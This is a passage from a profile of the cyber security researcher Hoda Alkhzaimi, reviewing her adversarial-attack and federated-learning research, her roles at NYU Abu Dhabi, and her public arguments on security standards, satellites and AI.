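All five types of model lost accuracy, and the losses grew quickly once the attack changed more than about 400 genes, though models based on decision trees were more resistant. Changing random genes to random values was also effective but much easier to detect. The researchers measured this by treating the data as a signal and comparing its frequency spectrum before and after each attack, on a scale where 1 means identical. On the cancer data, the targeted attack scored about 0.9 and the random one less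 than 0.01. But the targeted attack scored only 0.35 to 0.71 for cancers that the model missed, which could be the most dangerous mistakes, so it was easiest to detect in those cases.

Two established attacks that also work without access to a model's internals left accuracy on the cancer data at 97% or higher. Auto-PGD, which does use the internals, cut the three neural networks' accuracy to 12% or less and scored at least 0.96 for similarity, better than FIMBA. On the COVID-19 data, FIMBA was harder to detect than Auto-PGD. The COVID-19 cells came from a collection covering only 26 people, so the results may not carry over to new patients.

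FIMBA still requires the attacker to query the model and have suitable data. For attackers without such data, the researchers built a generator that made 1,000 poisoned samples in about 45 seconds. They called the samples believable, but this seems overstated because structural similarity to the real data was only 0.55 for cancer and 0.41 for COVID-19.

### Trust in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. The server sends out the current model, each selected device trains it on local data, and the server combines the devices' updates into a new version. A malicious device can spoil the model by sending back bad updates, and a malicious server can misuse the updates it receives.

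Alkhzaimi and five co-authors worked on this problem in a 2023 conference paper, *Towards Mutual Trust-Based Matching For Federated Learning Client Selection*. *Enhancing Mutual Trustworthiness in Federated Learning for Data-Rich Smart Cities* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian et al., 2024), which she wrote with seven co-authors, presents a fuller system in which devices and servers choose each other. It was published in the IEEE Internet of Things Journal in 2025.

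Servers check each device's use of processor, memory and bandwidth for values far outside the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the measurements. If the middle half of devices use between 40% and 60% of their processors, for example, the range is 20 points wide. The usual rule allows one and a half times that width, or 30 points, on either side, so it would flag anything below 10% or above 90%. The 2024 version of the paper has a plus sign where the formula for the lower limit needs a minus, presumably by mistake, because the printed rule would flag at least three quarters of the devices.

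Devices assess a new server by recommendations from other devices, and give more weight to recommenders with a good record. Each device then applies to the server it trusts most. A server accepts devices until it has enough, then replaces one whenever a more trusted device applies.

The researchers simulated 200 devices and two servers, each of which picked 20 devices per round for 100 rounds. The task was to sort small images into ten categories. They compared the new system with ordinary federated learning, which picks devices at random. When 80% of the devices were untrustworthy, the new system was about 72% accurate on handwritten digits, while random selection fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. Each server picked an average of 2.68 untrustworthy devices out of 20, compared with 16.06 under random selection. Together, the servers using the new system found most of the 40 trustworthy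 devices.

Random selection is an easy baseline to beat, though, because it does nothing to avoid bad devices. Several of the systems that Wehbi and colleagues reviewed are designed to avoid them, and a test against those would have been more informative. Resource use is also only an indirect sign of honesty. A device that trains on deliberately mislabelled images does about as much computation as an honest one, so it could pass the servers' check and still damage the model. Wehbi and colleagues left another danger, collusion between devices, for future work.

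## What posts has she held since 2016, and what has she argued in public?

Since 2016, Alkhzaimi has moved from directing the Center for Cyber Security to serving as associate vice provost, a post focused on turning research into products and companies. Ozgur Sinanoglu now directs the Center. She has argued publicly that attacks move much faster than the rules meant to stop them, and that governments should require developers to build in security from the start.

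### The Center for Cyber Security

When NYU Abu Dhabi announced her appointment in October 2016, she became the first Emirati woman to direct the Center. She was probably not a founding member, although several biographies call her one, including one from the Milken Institute, which warns that speakers write their own biographies and that it does not verify them. NYU Abu Dhabi's *Not Just a Technology Problem*, from April 2016, describes an established team under the computer scientist Nasir Memon, and the Center's list of former members includes a master's student who left in 2013, when Alkhzaimi was a doctoral student in Denmark.

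About four years into the job, she told the Geneva Centre for Security Policy in an interview that her Center had brought in lawyers, social scientists and economists because security was not a purely technical problem. Ramesh Karri, one of the Center's lead researchers, had made the same argument before she arrived, so she was continuing an existing approach.

Much of the Center's research is nonetheless technical. In 2018 NYU Abu Dhabi listed its areas as network security, digital forensics, trusted hardware, smart grids, cryptology and the economics of information security. The 2025–26 list in the university's *News and Announcements* adds machine learning, industrial control systems, construction and biochips (miniature laboratories that test tiny samples of fluid). Researchers at the Center have found Wi-Fi flaws that led to security patches, and have shown that the timing of text-message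 delivery reports can reveal where a phone user is. They also work on logic locking, which makes a chip work properly only after someone loads the right secret key, so a factory that makes extra copies can't sell them as working chips. Alkhzaimi appears in the same news mainly for appointments and events, such as co-chairing the fifth UAE Cyber Security Symposium.

### Who directs it now

The university's pages are inconsistent about the directorship. NYU Abu Dhabi's *Ozgur Sinanoglu* page lists him as director, managing director and lead principal investigator, and the Center's news listed him as director in January 2026. NYU Abu Dhabi's *Team* page places him at the top and does not include Alkhzaimi among current members or alumni.

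The text of her NYU Abu Dhabi profile still lists her as director, but the titles above it are only research assistant professor and associate vice provost. Her World Economic Forum biography has the same mismatch. Her page at NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school in New York, gives director as her only title. All three pages use the same biography, which nobody seems to have updated, so the Center's staff list is better evidence of her current role.

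The date of the change is less certain. An undated item among the Center's 2021 news calls her "co-director for strategic partnerships", which suggests that she was already sharing the job. The World Economic Forum's *Cybersecurity 2023* (2023) still introduced her as director. In January 2025 she appeared at the Forum's annual meeting in Davos as associate vice provost, according to Digital Watch's *Cutting through Cyber Complexity / DAVOS 2025* (2025). She probably changed posts between the two events, though the organisers may have used whichever title seemed most relevant.

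The 2023 page also lists her as founder and director of EMARATSEC (Emerging Advanced Research Acceleration for Technologies, Security and Cryptology), which she describes as a research lab and center at NYU Abu Dhabi. Her biographies give no founding date or staff for it and credit no particular paper or product to it, so its output is hard to separate from her own publications.

### Councils, boards and later degrees

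The World Economic Forum's Global Future Councils are expert groups that each advise on one subject for a fixed term. *Dr Hoda Al Khzaimi*, a biography from ISAIL, an Indian society for AI and law, calls her co-chair of the council on cyber security. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dr Hoda A Al Khzaimi* says she has held the post for more than six years. The Forum's own profile of her mentions no council or term. The Forum's *WEF GFC 2025 2026 Concept note* sets the current term at two years, ending in December 2026. If earlier terms were as long, she would have served more than three terms. The co-chair post is plausible, since the Forum has repeatedly given her a platform, but only speaker biographies report it.

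Her other outside roles vary in how well they are supported:

| Role | Source | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser, Secure Systems Research Centre at the Technology Innovation Institute | NYU Abu Dhabi | Her employer |
| Advisory council member, ISAIL | ISAIL | The organisation itself |
| Adviser, XRSI, a group concerned with safety in virtual reality | Metaverse Safety Week | Event biography |
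| President, Emirates Digital Association for Women | GCSP | Interview |
| Board member, Institute for Strategic Risk Management | GCSP | Interview |
| Ambassador and chief executive, Women in Artificial Intelligence | ISAIL | Biography only |
| Board member, Sandooq Al Watan and the Dubai World Congress for Self-Driving Transport | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | Biography only |
| Co-founder, Blueverse and Virtual Satellites | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | Biography only |

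When she spoke to GCSP, she talked most about the Emirates Digital Association for Women. Eight women had founded it five or six years earlier, and a government ministry partly funded it. She said that global statistics showed a shortage of women in science and engineering, but that the UAE had no such shortage, and that the founders wanted figures that reflected their own region. The association also runs programmes for men and children.

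NYU Abu Dhabi lists an MBA and an LLM (a master's degree in law) in addition to her science degrees. According to ISAIL, she has a master's in business management from London Business School and one in international business law from Sorbonne University. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East also mentions ESCP Business School, Columbia and Cambridge, but doesn't specify what she studied there. None of these sources gives dates.

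### Attacks in seconds, standards in years

In the GCSP interview, Alkhzaimi said that attacks can happen in seconds, while the standards meant to address them take three years. She made the point again at Davos on 22 January 2025, on a panel with two government ministers and the heads of two security companies. She said an attack launched in seconds could take down infrastructure worth perhaps $100 billion, but getting governments and companies to agree on a law might take years. Arab News' *Cybersecurity technology needs to move faster, says WEF panel* (2025) reported her as saying that the damaged systems take months and years to rebuild, but in Digital Watch's transcript she was talking about the time it takes to write rules.

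Her main example was Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline that shut down after a ransomware attack in May 2021. At most, the last step of that attack took "seconds." Jay Chaudhry, founder of the security company Zscaler, told the same panel that the attackers used stolen credentials to enter the company's network, moved around until they found the billing system, and encrypted it. They had been inside for about a week. Alkhzaimi also cited SolarWinds, whose attackers hid malicious code in a software update that about 18,000 customers received. Those attackers went unnoticed for months.

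The defenders had time to notice both attacks, so slow rule-making can't be the whole explanation. Robert M. Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told the panel that many infrastructure companies have no idea what is happening inside their plants. In his view, basic measures work but companies aren't taking them. A faster standard would help little if companies ignored it, although a binding one could force them to act.

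The ministers' countries had legislated at different speeds. Gobind Singh Deo said Malaysia had put a cyber security bill before parliament in March 2024, and it was already law when he spoke ten months later. Spain had only just launched an act to carry out NIS2, an EU directive adopted in 2022.

Alkhzaimi proposed that scientists, mathematicians, technologists and policymakers write standards together. That might produce better standards, but involving more groups could also slow the work.

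She gave autonomous cars as one example of the delay. Security specialists start with a threat model, a list of a system's weaknesses and the attacks that could exploit them. They use it to estimate the likely damage and plan how to limit it. She told GCSP that this method fails when a company sells a product to the public without considering security, and that no risk management standard existed for autonomous cars.

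Such rules were already on the way, and cover ordinary cars as well as automated ones. UN Regulation No. 155, which took effect in January 2021, requires manufacturers to assess and manage security risks throughout a vehicle's life. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A matching technical standard, ISO/SAE 21434, followed in August 2021 after about five years of work, longer than the three years she complained of. The US has not joined the agreement behind the UN regulation, so manufacturers there don't have to follow it.

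The regulation also suggests a way around the delay. It requires each manufacturer to monitor for new attacks and respond to them, so regulators don't have to rewrite it whenever an attack appears. This is close to the "agile mechanism" she asked for, but it works only if the authorities can tell whether a manufacturer is doing the monitoring.

### Making security by design compulsory

In her 2023 video for the World Economic Forum, Alkhzaimi argued that security by design should be mandatory for any new technology. Security by design means building protection into a technology from the start of its development.

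At Davos, she said companies compete to reach the market first because an early lead brings economic advantages later, which helps explain why she wants a legal duty. Security work delays a launch, and most buyers can't tell a secure product from an insecure one, so a company that does this work may lose customers to one that skips it. A rule that applies to both companies removes this disadvantage.

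Chaudhry agreed that developers should build security into their applications from the start. He accepted some regulation but said "over-regulation is always bad", so they disagreed mainly about how far the law should enforce good engineering.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, will require manufacturers of most products with digital elements to consider security risks during design and provide security updates after sale. The European Commission proposed the law in September 2022, a year before Alkhzaimi's video, and most of its requirements apply only from December 2027. This five-year delay supports her complaint about speed.

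She proposed a duty covering "any new technology", which would go further than the EU's act. The act largely exempts open-source software that its developers don't commercialise. Volunteers often write such software, and many would stop publishing it if they had to meet the same requirements as a large company.

### Satellites as critical infrastructure

In October 2025 Alkhzaimi and two specialists from the Dubai Electronic Security Center, AlBlooshi and Ahmad, applied the argument to satellites in *Why cyber resilience in space is essential for economic security*. They called on governments to treat space assets as critical infrastructure, alongside power grids and water supplies. They put the value of the space economy at more than $630 billion in 2023. By 2024 there were over 11,500 active satellites, and commercial operators ran 80% of them.

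A satellite service depends on the satellite, ground stations, radio links and users' equipment, and a failure in one part can spread to the others. The article's best example of an attack is the 2022 attack on KA-SAT, a European communications satellite, which disrupted more than 40,000 terminals and impaired military and emergency communications. AlBlooshi and colleagues also cited a Starlink outage in July 2025 that was caused by a software failure and affected millions of users. It shows how much people depend on satellites but is weaker evidence about attacks.

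The KA-SAT attackers got in through the ground network and disabled customers' modems, but did not harm the satellite. Ordinary network security might have stopped them. This fits Lee's point about the basics and the article's warning that ground systems are especially vulnerable because they often use conventional IT. The attack gives less support to redesigning the satellites.

Their third example was interference with GPS, which has affected thousands of flights in Europe. Attackers can jam the signal with radio noise or spoof it by broadcasting a false one. Digital signatures help against spoofing by letting a receiver check who sent the message, and Europe's Galileo navigation system introduced them in 2025. They don't help against jamming, which keeps the message from reaching the receiver, so aircraft need other means of navigation when the signal is jammed.

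AlBlooshi and colleagues proposed four technical remedies:

- Security by design, from the first line of code.
- Zero-trust architecture, which checks every user, device and connection continuously instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network.
- Tighter control of supply chains, because compromised hardware or firmware could endanger a whole constellation.
- Systems that can keep working and recover after a breach, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

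Old satellites are an obstacle because many stay in service for 15 years or more, and operators often can't patch or replace them. AlBlooshi and colleagues wrote that more than 1,700 satellites launched before 2000 were still operational, but this is almost certainly wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that kept a database of working satellites, counted only about 1,700 in total in 2017, including many launched after 2000. The article's figure may include old satellites that are still in orbit but no longer work. Unpatchable satellites are a real problem, but a much smaller one than the article suggests.

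Cost is harder to overcome. Commercial operators save money by using off-the-shelf components and open-source code, which may not be designed to withstand determined attackers. The article recommends that governments refuse to buy from operators with poor security, but this would have less effect on companies that sell mainly to consumers.

The law also has gaps. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 doesn't mention cyber security, and no international framework fully covers it. National rules differ, so an operator could choose a country with weak ones. Europe already has part of what the article proposes, because NIS2 includes operators of ground-based space infrastructure among its critical sectors.

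AlBlooshi and colleagues suggested adapting the norms UN groups have developed for state behaviour in cyberspace. One is that states should not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public. This norm is voluntary, and Russia had accepted it at the UN years before the KA-SAT attack, which the EU, the UK and the US blame on Russia. Calling satellites critical infrastructure might therefore impose stricter duties on operators without deterring hostile governments, especially when armies use the same commercial satellites.

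### Statements on AI

Her only detailed public statements on AI come from the Davos panel. Her other talks are known mainly by title, such as *The Future of IoT Security* and "Are We Ready for the Age of AI?", a session that the Dubai Future Foundation lists in *Prof. Hoda Alkhzaimi*.

At Davos she argued that commercial growth was driving the release of AI tools that were not yet safe or trustworthy. She said companies were giving the public a technology that was "30% reliable", and people were normalizing its hallucinations by calling them poetic and artistic. Academic work on reducing bias, she said, was moving more slowly than the companies. She didn't say what the 30% referred to, and a single figure means little when reliability varies so much between tasks. AI models have also improved greatly since January 2025. Her FIMBA experiments are better evidence that AI can fail under attack.

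She praised the EU's risk-based regulation but said it left attribution, or tracing who is behind an attack, unclear. Attackers could therefore use AI platforms in other regions and escape punishment. Lee described a similar difficulty with industrial accidents. If a refinery explodes and its owner hasn't already collected the right data, nobody may be able to tell whether a cyberattack or a maintenance fault caused it. But the EU's AI Act mainly sets duties for those who develop and use AI systems. Tracing criminals depends more on police cooperation and technical records, so stricter AI rules would solve only part of the problem.

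Alkhzaimi also said that legal rights mean little when technology can't deliver them. Her example was the right to be forgotten, because no algorithm can erase a person's traces from the whole internet. This is true, but the European right is narrower. A person can ask a particular company to delete data, or a search engine to remove certain results, and both can usually comply. Her objection is stronger for AI models, since removing one person's data from a trained model is difficult without retraining it.

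She was also concerned about which countries can take part in developing AI. She blamed a "chip act", which she did not identify, for holding back hardware development outside a few regions. According to Digital Watch, she called for shared knowledge and accessible research platforms. Trade policy does limit who can buy advanced chips, but a leading chip factory costs more than $10 billion, so most countries couldn't build one even without such laws. Shared access to computing would probably help them sooner.
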